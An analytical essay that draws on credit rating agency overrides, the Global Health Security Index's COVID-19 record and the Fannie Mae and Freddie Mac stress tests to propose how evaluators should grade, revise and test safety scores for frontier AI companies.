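But after adjusting for the year, the type of asset and the interest rate at issuance, Griffin and colleagues found that the odds of default for CDOs with one rating were about a third of the odds for CDOs with two. They counted a CDO as defaulting when it broke conditions in its contract, so the result doesn't depend on an agency's later opinion.

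Only about 11 per cent of the CDOs had a single rating, and banks may have sought two ratings for the deals about which investors most needed reassurance. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite pattern, but they studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDO tranches, and their data ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades.

The evidence is also less clear for S&P than for Moody's. S&P's overrides tended to be lower, and sometimes negative, when Moody's model was stricter, although S&P had no competitive reason to give less than its own model allowed. This may be because banks designed their CDOs around Moody's model, or because S&P considered risks that Moody's model happened to capture.

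The agencies' later downgrades are harder to explain as honest judgement. If an override had reflected a real strength of the CDO, the agency should have kept giving credit for it. Instead, both agencies downgraded CDOs more when they had made larger upward overrides. Where S&P had originally judged the assets riskier than Moody's had, it also downgraded the CDOs more than Moody's did. Once the fees were no longer at stake, the agencies moved back towards their models' original results.

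Ratings shopping still matters, because an agency has little reason to cater to a bank that can't go elsewhere. But publishing every rating a bank requested would not have solved the problem, because investors would have seen two AAAs and no refusals.

### What judgement is for

The agencies never claimed that their models alone decided the ratings. Fitch, whose criteria Griffin and Tang quote, described ratings as the result of a formal committee process and "not simply model output". S&P's president said in *Testimony of Deven Sharma* that committees bring "greater breadth of experience and judgment" to the analysis. This defence is reasonable, because an analyst who knew that a lender had stopped checking borrowers' incomes would have been right to overrule a model that treated that lender's loans like any others.

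When the US Justice Department threatened to sue S&P over CDO ratings from 2007, S&P also argued in *Standard & Poor's Says Civil Lawsuit Threatened By DOJ Is Without Legal Merit And Unjustified* (2013) that other agencies had independently given the same CDOs the same ratings. That agreement would be good evidence if the agencies had worked separately, but it is much weaker if each was adjusting its ratings towards the others'.

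The agencies could have defended their judgement better if they had written down the reasons for it. SEC staff who examined them in 2008 found that they often made "out of model" adjustments, as Risk.net reported in *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*. According to the magazine CFO, the staff also criticised the agencies for not documenting why they made these adjustments. US rules now require an agency to record the reason for any material difference between the rating its model implies and the rating it gives.

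An agency can avoid a departure from its model by changing the model. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Motion for Partial Summary Disposition* describes how S&P did this with commercial mortgage securities after the crisis. In late 2010 its analysts began using a less conservative figure for borrowers' yearly loan payments. In one deal, this cut the loss protection needed for a AAA rating from 20.5 to 14.5 per cent. S&P won one such deal in 2010 before the change and eight in the first seven months of 2011. S&P told investors in its reports that it was still using the stricter figure.

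S&P settled with the SEC in 2015 and admitted some of the facts, including the looser calculation and the misleading reports. Comparing the new model's output with the final ratings might have revealed no override. A record of overrides must therefore include changes to the model or rubric, such as those Moody's reportedly made when it corrected its CPDO model.

### When companies change their promises

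An evaluator who checks whether an AI company follows its safety framework is using a standard that the company wrote and can change. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. The Institute describes version 3.0 of the policy as a "walk-back" on pausing and wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Since 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise much. Google DeepMind said in its own 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend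 on whether other developers adopted them. The Institute accuses Google DeepMind of "backsliding" and finds it unclear who could halt a release without the agreement of the company's executives. The Institute includes Meta among the four companies but makes no separate recommendation about Meta's pledge.

The main argument for making a pledge depend on what rivals do is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies have publicly called for a pause. The same argument explains how they can do so while declining to pause alone, since they may sincerely want a joint pause.

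But conditions like these make the pledges fail together. If four companies each promise to hold back unless a rival goes ahead, one release frees the other three from their promises. Like four safeguards that share a flaw, the four promises offer little more protection than the weakest one.

The index's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said that companies used to promise to release new systems only with suitable safeguards, but now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The companies would probably reply that they still assess the danger before each release. Axios wrote that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

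Four of the companies, along with xAI, also published longer and more detailed frameworks over the same period. A rubric that rewards detail could therefore raise a company's score in the year it dropped its most important promise.

#### Grading against a moving standard

The simplest protection is to keep a dated copy of each promise and grade the company against both the old version and the new one. Suppose a company promised in 2024 not to release a model until its safeguards were ready. In 2026 it adds an exception for when a rival has released a similar model, then releases a model under that exception. The release complies with the 2026 promise but breaks the 2024 one. Grading the company only against the 2026 version would reward it for weakening the promise.

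Some changes are improvements, such as dropping a test that no longer measures anything dangerous or replacing a vague threshold with a measurable one. The evaluator can ask what new evidence led to the change and whether the new rule would allow any release that the old one would have blocked. A company that revises a limit two years before its models come near it deserves more trust than one that does so in the month its models reach it. Until the company has given a good reason for the change, the evaluator should treat the older promise as the standard.

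The evaluator's rubric will also change, and readers need to know how much of any change in score comes from the revision. Suppose a company scored 2.3 last year and scores 2.5 this year on a revised rubric. The evaluator applies the old rubric to this year's evidence and gets 2.2. On the old rubric, the company's score fell by 0.1, so the revision added 0.3. In the United States, the SEC (2020) similarly requires credit rating agencies to announce material changes of method promptly, with the reasons and the likely effect on existing ratings.

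### Keeping a record of overrides

Griffin and Tang could measure S&P's overrides only because S&P had a model result to compare with the rating. Nobody could do the same for the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers assign letter grades directly from the evidence. If a reviewer gave a company the benefit of the doubt, the published result wouldn't show it.

An evaluator needs to produce a score from fixed rules before anyone applies judgement. The people who score the company shouldn't yet know what grade it hopes for or what other evaluators have given it. Once they have finished, the evaluator dates and saves the score and doesn't alter it, even if the final grade is different.

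Anyone who then wants to change the grade has to enter the change in a log. Here are three entries from an imaginary one, using the same four-point scale as the index:

| Area | Rubric score | Proposed score | Proposed by | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, security | 2.0 | 1.5 | Security specialist | A contractor's account stayed open for three months after the contractor left, and the rubric has no question about contractors |
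| Company B, governance | 1.8 | 2.1 | Lead evaluator | The board gained the power to stop a release after the evidence deadline |
| Company C, risk testing | 2.4 | 2.7 | Client manager | Another evaluator gave the company a B- |

The first two reasons are facts about the companies that the rubric missed and a colleague can check. The third is catering, and the evaluator should reject it. Few people would write down such a reason openly, but requiring one that someone can check makes the change harder to pass off as judgement. It would also help to bar anyone who deals with the company commercially from proposing overrides, and to require a second signature on upward ones, since an overly generous grade is the more dangerous mistake.

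#### Publishing the total

Each override can look sensible on its own even if most of them move scores in the same direction. The evaluator should therefore publish how many overrides it made, how many were upward and how much they changed the average score. For example, if it changes six of nine companies' scores, five upward and one downward, for a net gain of 1.5 points, the average score rises by 0.17.

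Five upward overrides out of six are weak evidence of bias. If upward and downward changes were equally likely, at least five of six would be upward about one time in nine. If the next two editions show the same pattern, 15 of the 18 overrides will have been upward. On the same assumption, the chance of at least 15 is about 1 in 265.

A lopsided record of exceptions doesn't prove that the evaluator is giving in to pressure, because the rubric might be too strict. In that case the evaluator should change the rubric openly and apply the change to every company, instead of repeatedly making the same exception. S&P's overrides of its model averaged 18.2 points in 2007. By then, S&P should have either explained what was wrong with the model or stopped overriding it.

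The same record would be useful inside AI companies. The Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Until it does, an evaluator can ask how often the leaders have used that power, in which direction and why. If they have overruled the group six times, each time to allow a release it opposed, that is better evidence about OpenAI's governance than the company framework's description of the group.

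#### Letting dissent stand

Disagreement within a rating agency can contain useful information. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards, and the CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. The agency seems to have ignored the warning from its monitoring staff.

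Investors couldn't see such disagreements, so they couldn't act on them. Griffin and colleagues found that neither the overrides nor the differences between S&P's and Moody's assumptions affected the interest investors demanded.

An evaluator of AI companies could publish a short dissent beside the grade. If five graders think a company deserves a C and one thinks it deserves an F because its monitoring has never caught a real attack, readers should see the F and the reason for it. The dissenter may be wrong, but averaging the grades would reduce the dissent to a slightly lower C. Some dissenters may be reluctant to attach their names, so the evaluator could publish the argument anonymously. The graders should not have to negotiate until they all agree, because the most persistent person could then decide the grade.

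#### Testing whether the overrides helped

The evaluator should return to each override later and ask whether the original score or the changed one was more accurate. The SEC uses a similar idea for credit ratings. A 2009 rule required rating agencies to keep the full history of every current rating, partly so that SEC staff could check whether the agencies were following their own methods. Larger agencies also had to publish the histories of a random 10% of their issuer-paid ratings.

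AI evaluators have no catastrophes to count, so they have to check an override against evidence that is available sooner, such as the next full audit or an unannounced drill. When overriding Company B's score, the lead evaluator could predict that the board would use its new power if a release failed a safety check. If, in the following year, the board lets through two releases that failed a check, the rubric's 1.8 was the better score. Whoever judges the result shouldn't know which score came from the rubric and which from the override, or they may favour their colleagues' judgement.

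If the original scores usually turn out to be more accurate than the overrides, the evaluator should allow fewer and smaller overrides. If one specialist's overrides are usually right, the rubric probably lacks a question that the specialist knows to ask, and the evaluator should add it.

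## Checking whether preparedness scores predict performance

An evaluator can follow a rubric exactly, record every override and still produce scores that don't predict how well anyone copes with a disaster. Nobody can yet check AI preparedness scores against a catastrophe, but two preparedness scores in other fields were followed by the kind of disaster they covered. The Global Health Security Index graded countries' readiness for epidemics in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. A US government stress test measured whether the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive a housing slump. Both companies were still passing it in mid-2008, shortly before the government took them over.

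### Countries graded before COVID-19

Three organisations produced the health index: the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries on 140 questions, using public information from bodies such as the World Health Organization, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. Five of the six categories covered prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, risk environment, covered conditions such as how well the government works and whether people trust it. The method resembles that of the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers also grade mostly public evidence.

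NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported an average score of 40.2 out of 100 and warned of severe weaknesses around the world. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both fell in the top band, "most prepared", which began at 66.7.

Within months the ranking looked badly wrong. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries by their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands came last, though it was third in the index, and New Zealand came first, though it was 35th in the index. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal,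 so countries with better index scores tended to do worse.

Some of the data were poor. The recovery rate came out at 124 per cent for New Zealand, which is impossible, and below 1 per cent for the United Kingdom, which probably reflects how the government kept records. But a simpler measure didn't give the expected result either. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, so better-scored countries tended to have slightly more deaths.

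NTI's *Risky Business* replied that the United States had the world's highest score but not its best response, and that every country had important gaps. This is consistent with what NTI said in 2019. But a reader who saw a country labelled "most prepared" would have had little reason to expect it to do worse than most of its peers.

### Why later studies found the opposite

The early comparisons were biased against countries that detected more of their COVID-19 deaths. Good laboratories help a country detect these deaths, and they also raised its score on the index. Countries with weak testing could record only one death in every 50 or 100. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and age is the main risk factor for dying of COVID-19.

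*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of correcting for each problem in turn. The table gives the difference in death rate, 300 days after a country's first case, associated with a 10 per cent higher index score among countries of similar income.

| Deaths compared | Change in death rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
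| Corrected for missing deaths | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Also corrected for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 183 countries over 2020 and 2021. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, which include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people it would have lost if every age group had died at the US rate.

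Suppose two countries each have 1,500 excess deaths per million people. At US rates for each age group, the older country would have had 3,000 per million and the younger one 500. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.5 for the older country and 3 for the younger one, so the older country did far better for its age.

Before the age correction, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so better scores were associated with fewer excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, which appeared during the pandemic, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results.

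The relationship between scores and deaths also depends on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked it in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with better scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with better scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55).

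These results only partly support the index. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. It also vanished when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates of excess deaths, which came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, which they say rely more heavily on reported deaths. Many countries don't register every death, so all three sets of estimates depend partly on models, and the index seemed to work with only one of them. Several of the researchers had also helped to produce the index.

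Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the modelling by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Better scores again went with lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they compared countries only within the advanced or emerging group, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. This suggests that much of the index's success came from identifying rich, well-run countries, which can be done without its 140 questions. The groups were small, however, so the result doesn't prove that the index adds nothing.

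### What the index left out

In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe their December 2025 study, which used the 2019 scores and separated islands from other places. For a non-island place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted 26.7 fewer, even after they allowed for income and corruption. Among the 47 islands, scores made no meaningful difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere.

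Boyd and colleagues conclude that islands did well because they could control their borders, and that the index should emphasize border control much more. New Zealand ranked only 107th in the world for early detection, but a country that keeps a virus out has fewer cases to detect. Governments also had to use their geographic advantage, since being an island didn't protect the United Kingdom.

The index also did poorly at measuring whether leaders would use the resources their country had. The United States had the top score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower ratio of excess to expected deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame different policies in different states, rules that delayed early testing, and mixed messages to the public. The category closest to these problems, risk environment, correlated most strongly with deaths (−0.59). It was also the United States' worst category,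 at 19th in the world, but strong scores in the other five kept its overall score high.

An AI company can likewise have safety tools but fail to act on their warnings. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a monitoring alert. Scoring a company on whether it has a monitoring tool would not reveal this problem.

### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

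Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee mortgages that other investors hold. By June 2008 they owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of US home loans. Congress had created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), in 1992 and told it to set their minimum capital with a stress test, which calculates whether a firm would survive a specified disaster.

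The disaster scenario lasted ten years. Interest rates rose or fell by up to 6 percentage points and stayed there, while mortgage losses across the country matched the worst that any sizeable region had suffered, which were on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Each company needed enough capital to stay solvent in every quarter, plus 30 per cent more to cover management and operational problems.

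In June 2002, OFHEO announced that both companies had passed, and its director called the test "state-of-the-art" (OFHEO, 2002). OFHEO reported that Fannie Mae needed $20.2 billion to pass and held $26.3 billion, while Freddie Mac needed $5.7 billion and held $21.4 billion.

#### A risk of "effectively zero"

Fannie Mae commissioned a study of how safe the test made it. In *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002) used past data to simulate three million possible futures. When the simulations started from recent conditions, only 65 contained a fall in interest rates as large as the test's, none contained as large a rise, and none matched the full scenario. They put the chance of so severe a shock at less than 1 in 500,000. They reasoned that if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held enough capital to survive it, their chance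 of failing had to be smaller still, or "effectively zero". On that reasoning, guaranteeing $1 trillion of the companies' debt would cost the government an expected $2 million.

That argument assumed that OFHEO would enforce the standard and that the companies would hold the required capital. The companies did hold it, by OFHEO's measure, in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. But the government took both over in September 2008 and eventually gave them $187.5 billion. One failure can't disprove a probability estimate, but the estimate of 1 in 500,000 was almost certainly wrong, because the failure came within six years.

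The mistake was treating the chance of the scenario as a ceiling on the chance of failure. The scenario combined extreme interest rates with heavy mortgage losses, but mortgage losses alone could ruin the companies. If the two shocks are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, both happen together 1 time in 10,000. But if either is enough to bankrupt a company, its chance of failing is about 1 in 50. A company could also fail in a milder slump if the test underestimated what the slump would cost.

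Stiglitz and colleagues had monthly interest rates from 1958 but only yearly mortgage losses from 1983. They acknowledged that rare events are hard to analyse and that OFHEO's model might leave out something important, but still considered the risk tiny.

#### What the post-mortem found

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had used mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often such loans default, and it never updated the estimates. In the crisis, defaults were four to five times what OFHEO's model predicted, even when Frame and colleagues entered the actual house prices.

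Borrowers had changed. In the old data, people who borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60 per cent, but by the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006.

The house-price path was also too mild. Prices fell by 11 per cent in the test and by almost 18 per cent in reality. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee a record fall, since a test harsh enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of the timing, because prices in the test rose for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are becoming most likely to default.

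The table shows when each version of the model would first have estimated losses on these mortgages at more than 0.45 per cent, the legal minimum capital for them.

| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | About early 2007 |
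| Also using credit scores, loan paperwork and local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have detected the problem in the quarter that the companies failed. The best version would have detected it two years earlier, but Frame and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which variables to add and what house prices had done.

Even that version showed the companies as safe in 2005, because the test covered only the loans they already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. When Congress had asked whether the test should include future loans, its audit office advised against it because any assumption about them would be speculative (GAO 2002). But leaving them out amounted to assuming that the companies would make no new loans. A grade for an AI company has the same fault if it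 covers only the models in use when the evidence was collected, because a more capable one may arrive within months. The evaluator could add a second grade for how well the company would cope if its next model were, say, twice as good at hacking.

OFHEO may have left its model unchanged partly because the law required it to publish every detail, so each change involved a cumbersome legal process. An evaluator can avoid this problem by announcing a fixed date for re-estimating the method when it announces the method itself.

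### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the results that people care about. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* gives the example of hospitals, where closer adherence to infection-control rules should go with fewer deaths after surgery. Hospitals perform enough operations for researchers to check this. Someone rating AI companies has to find outcomes that are also frequent enough to check but still related to catastrophe.

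#### Smaller failures

Boyd and two others had checked the health index in this way with figures from before the pandemic. Each extra 10 points was associated with a 4.8 per cent decrease in the share of deaths due to infectious diseases. *Global mapping of epidemic risk assessment toolkits* lists the correlation as −0.56. The index therefore met the minimum requirement of success on small events. But poor countries have both lower scores and more deaths from infectious diseases, and nobody could have learned from ordinary infections that closing borders would matter so much in a pandemic.

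For AI companies, the small events could be stolen passwords, filters that stop working, and near misses. The evaluator will face the same two problems as the early COVID-19 studies. Suppose Company A reports 12 security failures in a year and Company B reports 3, so B looks four times as safe. An outside team then plants 20 harmless faults at each company. A finds 16 of them and B finds 4. If they detect real failures at the same rates, A had 15 (12 ÷ 0.8) and B also had 15 (3 ÷ 0.2). A handles six times as many conversations, so B's failure rate per conversation is six times as high. A score that ranked A above B would therefore agree with the corrected rates, although it would have seemed wrong when compared with the reported counts.

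#### Promises and drills

When an evaluator publishes a company's grade, it can list the company's promises that have deadlines and later count how many were kept. For example, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so an evaluator could record now which of them it expects to be late. The evaluator should choose the promises, because a company that promises little can easily keep its promises.

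Drills come closer to the real event, but only their results are useful. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between excess deaths and the index's indicator for exercising response plans. A country can earn points for holding an exercise even if it goes badly. The evaluator should therefore check whether better-graded companies respond faster in drills.

Voluntary participation can distort this check. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* had usable scores for only 91 countries because Joint External Evaluations, which are health security assessments run with the WHO, are voluntary. The paper notes that countries that agree to an evaluation may differ from those that don't. Similarly, if only the four best-graded AI companies allow drills, the results can't show whether the grades distinguish well-prepared companies from poorly prepared ones.

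#### Agreement between teams

The correlation between two teams' scores limits how well either set of scores can predict any outcome. If the teams' errors are independent and equally large, neither team's scores can correlate with an outcome above the square root of the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the two sets correlate at only 0.36, then neither can correlate with any outcome above 0.6, however good the outcome data.

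But agreement doesn't show that the teams are right. The health index and the Joint External Evaluation scores had a correlation of 0.82, yet in mid-2020 higher scores on both were associated with more deaths. They agreed because they measured similar things, and leaving the same factor out of both, such as border control, would not reduce their agreement.

#### Forecasts tied to the grade

A grade is easier to test if the evaluator attaches forecasts to it. Suppose an evaluator gives each of the three best-graded companies an 80 per cent chance of passing a stolen-account drill, and each of the other six a 30 per cent chance. Two of the top three pass, and so do two of the other six.

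The Brier score measures the forecasts' error. For each company, the evaluator subtracts the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) from the forecast probability and squares the difference, then averages the squares across companies. A lower score is better. These forecasts score 0.23. Giving every company the average forecast, 47 per cent, would score 0.25, so the grades helped slightly. But if one more of the top three had failed, the graded forecasts would score 0.30 and the uniform ones 0.24, so one company's drill result determines whether the grades look useful.

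### What nine companies can establish

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, which is too few for most statistical tests. Suppose three of them suffer a serious security failure over the next two years. If the grades contain no information, all 84 possible groups of three are equally likely. The chance that the failures hit exactly the three lowest-graded companies is then 1 in 84, so that result would be good evidence for the grades. But the chance that at least two of the three failures hit that group is 19 in 84, or 23 per cent. If only one company fails and it is the lowest-graded, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 9, which doesn't meet the usual standard of 1 in 20.

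Correlations have the same problem. With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to meet that standard. The health index's correlation of −0.39 was convincing because it came from 183 countries, which put the true figure between about −0.51 and −0.26. The same correlation from nine companies would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from −0.84 to 0.37. An evaluator would need about 50 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that strong.

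Running more drills measures each company better but doesn't add companies to the sample. The evaluator also can't just search the index's 37 indicators for ones that predict failures, because about two of them would pass a test at the 0.05 threshold by luck. Ledesma and colleagues had the same problem with 57 measures, so they tightened their threshold from 0.05 to 0.0009, which cut the number of indicators and sub-indicators linked to fewer deaths from 30 to 18. With nine companies, hardly any result could meet such a strict threshold. The richest companies may also have the best grades and the fewest failures, as rich countries did, and comparing only companies of similar size would leave three or four.

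Evaluators could grade smaller developers too, since many of the ordinary failures that a grade should predict also happen at companies without a frontier model. They could also follow each company over time and check whether it responds to alerts faster after its monitoring score improves. Comparing a company with its own past performance controls for many of the differences between companies, though its performance may also change for reasons unrelated to its score.

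Before it has the results of any comparison, the evaluator should publish which outcome it will use, the date at which it will measure that outcome, and the corrections it will apply. Someone checking the health index could have reported that good scores went with more deaths, fewer deaths or neither, depending on which month and which estimate of excess deaths they chose.

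## Publishing, revising and withdrawing a grade

In 2007, investors and regulators were still relying on AAA ratings of mortgage securities months after the underlying borrowers had begun to miss payments. A grade for an AI company can go out of date even faster, because the company may release a new model a few weeks after the evaluator finishes. Before publishing a grade, the evaluator should therefore decide how long it lasts, what would prompt a review and how far others may rely on it.

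### How private ratings became law

The 1936 banking rule used private rating manuals to determine which bonds banks could buy. Regulators of insurers and pension funds later adopted similar rules, according to the Mercatus Center. In 1975 the SEC wanted brokers to hold more capital against riskier bonds and chose ratings to measure the risk. It worried that a bogus firm might sell AAA ratings to anyone, so it named the agencies whose ratings counted: Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It added only four more over the next 25 years, and mergers had cut the number back to three by the end of 2000.

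These rules rewarded anyone who could turn ordinary loans into highly rated securities. A bank had to hold capital worth 4 per cent of its mortgages, but only 1.6 per cent of its mortgage securities if they were rated AA or better. With $4 million of capital, it could hold $100 million of mortgages or $250 million of the securities, even if the securities were backed by the same kind of loans. Such banks could therefore easily buy more of a deal when a larger share of it earned a high rating.

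A legal threshold can also force many people to act at once. The ban on speculative bonds began to apply to savings institutions in 1989. They then had to sell large holdings of these bonds, and the market slumped.

Congress tried to reduce this reliance in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis, which required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, call the change incomplete because it doesn't apply to state and local governments or directly to international regulators. Even the Federal Reserve went back to ratings in an emergency. When it offered to buy corporate bonds in March 2020, it generally required the issuer to have held a rating of at least BBB- just before the announcement.

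The Mercatus Center proposed that regulators stop giving ratings legal force and make each bank justify the safety of the bonds it held. It expected that tighter rules for the agencies would keep out new competitors. But under its proposal, regulators would have to judge thousands of separate justifications, work that ratings had saved them.

This approach would be more practical for AI because there are so few frontier companies. A regulator could require a level 2 audit from the past six months and an explanation of every access request the company refused, instead of requiring a grade of C. Companies would then have less reason to look for an evaluator who would give them that grade.

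### Who pays when a grade is wrong

US rating agencies long defended their ratings as opinions entitled to the same free-speech protection as journalism, even when the issuer had paid for them. Investors can more easily sue a company's auditors. Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that auditors confirm what has already happened, whereas rating agencies judge future risks, which leaves more room for honest disagreement.

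Australian courts were stricter about the CPDO, the security that raised its bets after losses. Local councils in New South Wales had bought about A$16 million of the notes and lost roughly 90 per cent of their money. In 2012 the trial judge, Jagot, found S&P liable, along with ABN Amro and the firm that sold the councils the notes. An appeal court upheld the finding against S&P in 2014, in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*. Although S&P had no contract with the councils and had warned investors not to treat its ratings as recommendations, the court held that it owed the councils a duty of care because it knew investors would rely on the AAA rating, which they couldn't check themselves.

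S&P lost because it had no reasonable basis for the rating. For example, it had accepted ABN Amro's figure for the volatility of spreads without checking it. An agency that had checked the figure, recorded its reasons and still been wrong would have had a much better defence.

In the United States, the largest government cases ended in settlements:

| Settlement | Amount | What the agency acknowledged |
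|---|---|---|
| S&P with the SEC, New York and Massachusetts, January 2015 | $77 million | Some of the facts about its ratings of commercial mortgage securities |
| S&P with the Justice Department, 19 states and Washington, DC, February 2015 | $1.375 billion | Business concerns had partly influenced its decisions about updating models, despite its promises of independence |
| Moody's with the Justice Department, 21 states and Washington, DC, January 2017 | $864 million | It had used a more lenient standard for some securities than the one it had published |

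Neither agency admitted breaking the law in the two larger settlements. S&P had argued in court that its promises of independence and objectivity were "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The two settlements totalled about $2.2 billion, or half a per cent of the $420 billion lost on mortgage CDOs, though they covered other mortgage securities too. The agencies settled eight to ten years after the crash began, too late to influence the analysts who had assigned the ratings.

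#### Whether liability deters honest grading

An evaluator who could be ruined by one generous grade may refuse to assess difficult companies, write conclusions too vague to be wrong, or mark everyone down. Credit rating agencies reacted similarly in 2010 to an attempt to impose liability that Sangiorgi and Spatt describe as "spectacularly unsuccessful". Dodd-Frank exposed the agencies to lawsuits if issuers included their ratings in the official documents for a new security, and the agencies refused to let issuers include them. Because SEC rules required those documents to disclose the ratings, public sales of new asset-backed securities stalled. Within days the SEC suspended the requirement, and it later made the suspension indefinite.

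Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that rating agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings after the law passed. Investors also learned less from the agencies' downgrades than they had before. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating companies more harshly, without becoming more accurate.

Supporters of liability can answer that auditors face lawsuits and still sign accounts. The Australian court also punished carelessness, which an evaluator can avoid by keeping good records. The events of 2010 partly reflect the agencies' bargaining power, because the SEC had to either give way or leave a large market closed.

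Full liability wouldn't work for AI catastrophes, since the damage could be thousands of times what an evaluator owns. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead give the verifiers it licenses immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Proving negligence, as the plaintiffs did against S&P in Australia, would not be enough.

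Fathom, which supports the bill, relies instead on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. Under the July text, the government must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier reported the fault and the company ignored its advice. No catastrophe has to happen first, which is an advantage over a lawsuit. But someone has to discover the fault, and the verifier has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

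Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. One way to do this is to make evaluators liable for false statements of fact but not for reasonable forecasts that prove wrong. For example, an evaluator who falsely claims to have tested a model with its safeguards removed should be liable, perhaps up to several times the fee, but one who ran the tests and reasonably concluded that the safeguards were strong should not be liable if an attacker later gets past them.

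### Why downgrades came late and in bulk

On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime mortgage securities, and S&P warned that it might downgrade 612. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded or put under review more than 8,000 mortgage securities and CDO tranches, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

One reason for the delay was understaffing. The subcommittee found that Moody's had 26 surveillance analysts for more than 13,000 CDO securities in 2007, or about 500 each. An analyst working 220 days a year could spend less than half a day on each one. New ratings brought in much larger fees than a year of surveillance did. Both agencies had also tightened their mortgage models in 2006 without using the new versions to re-rate existing securities.

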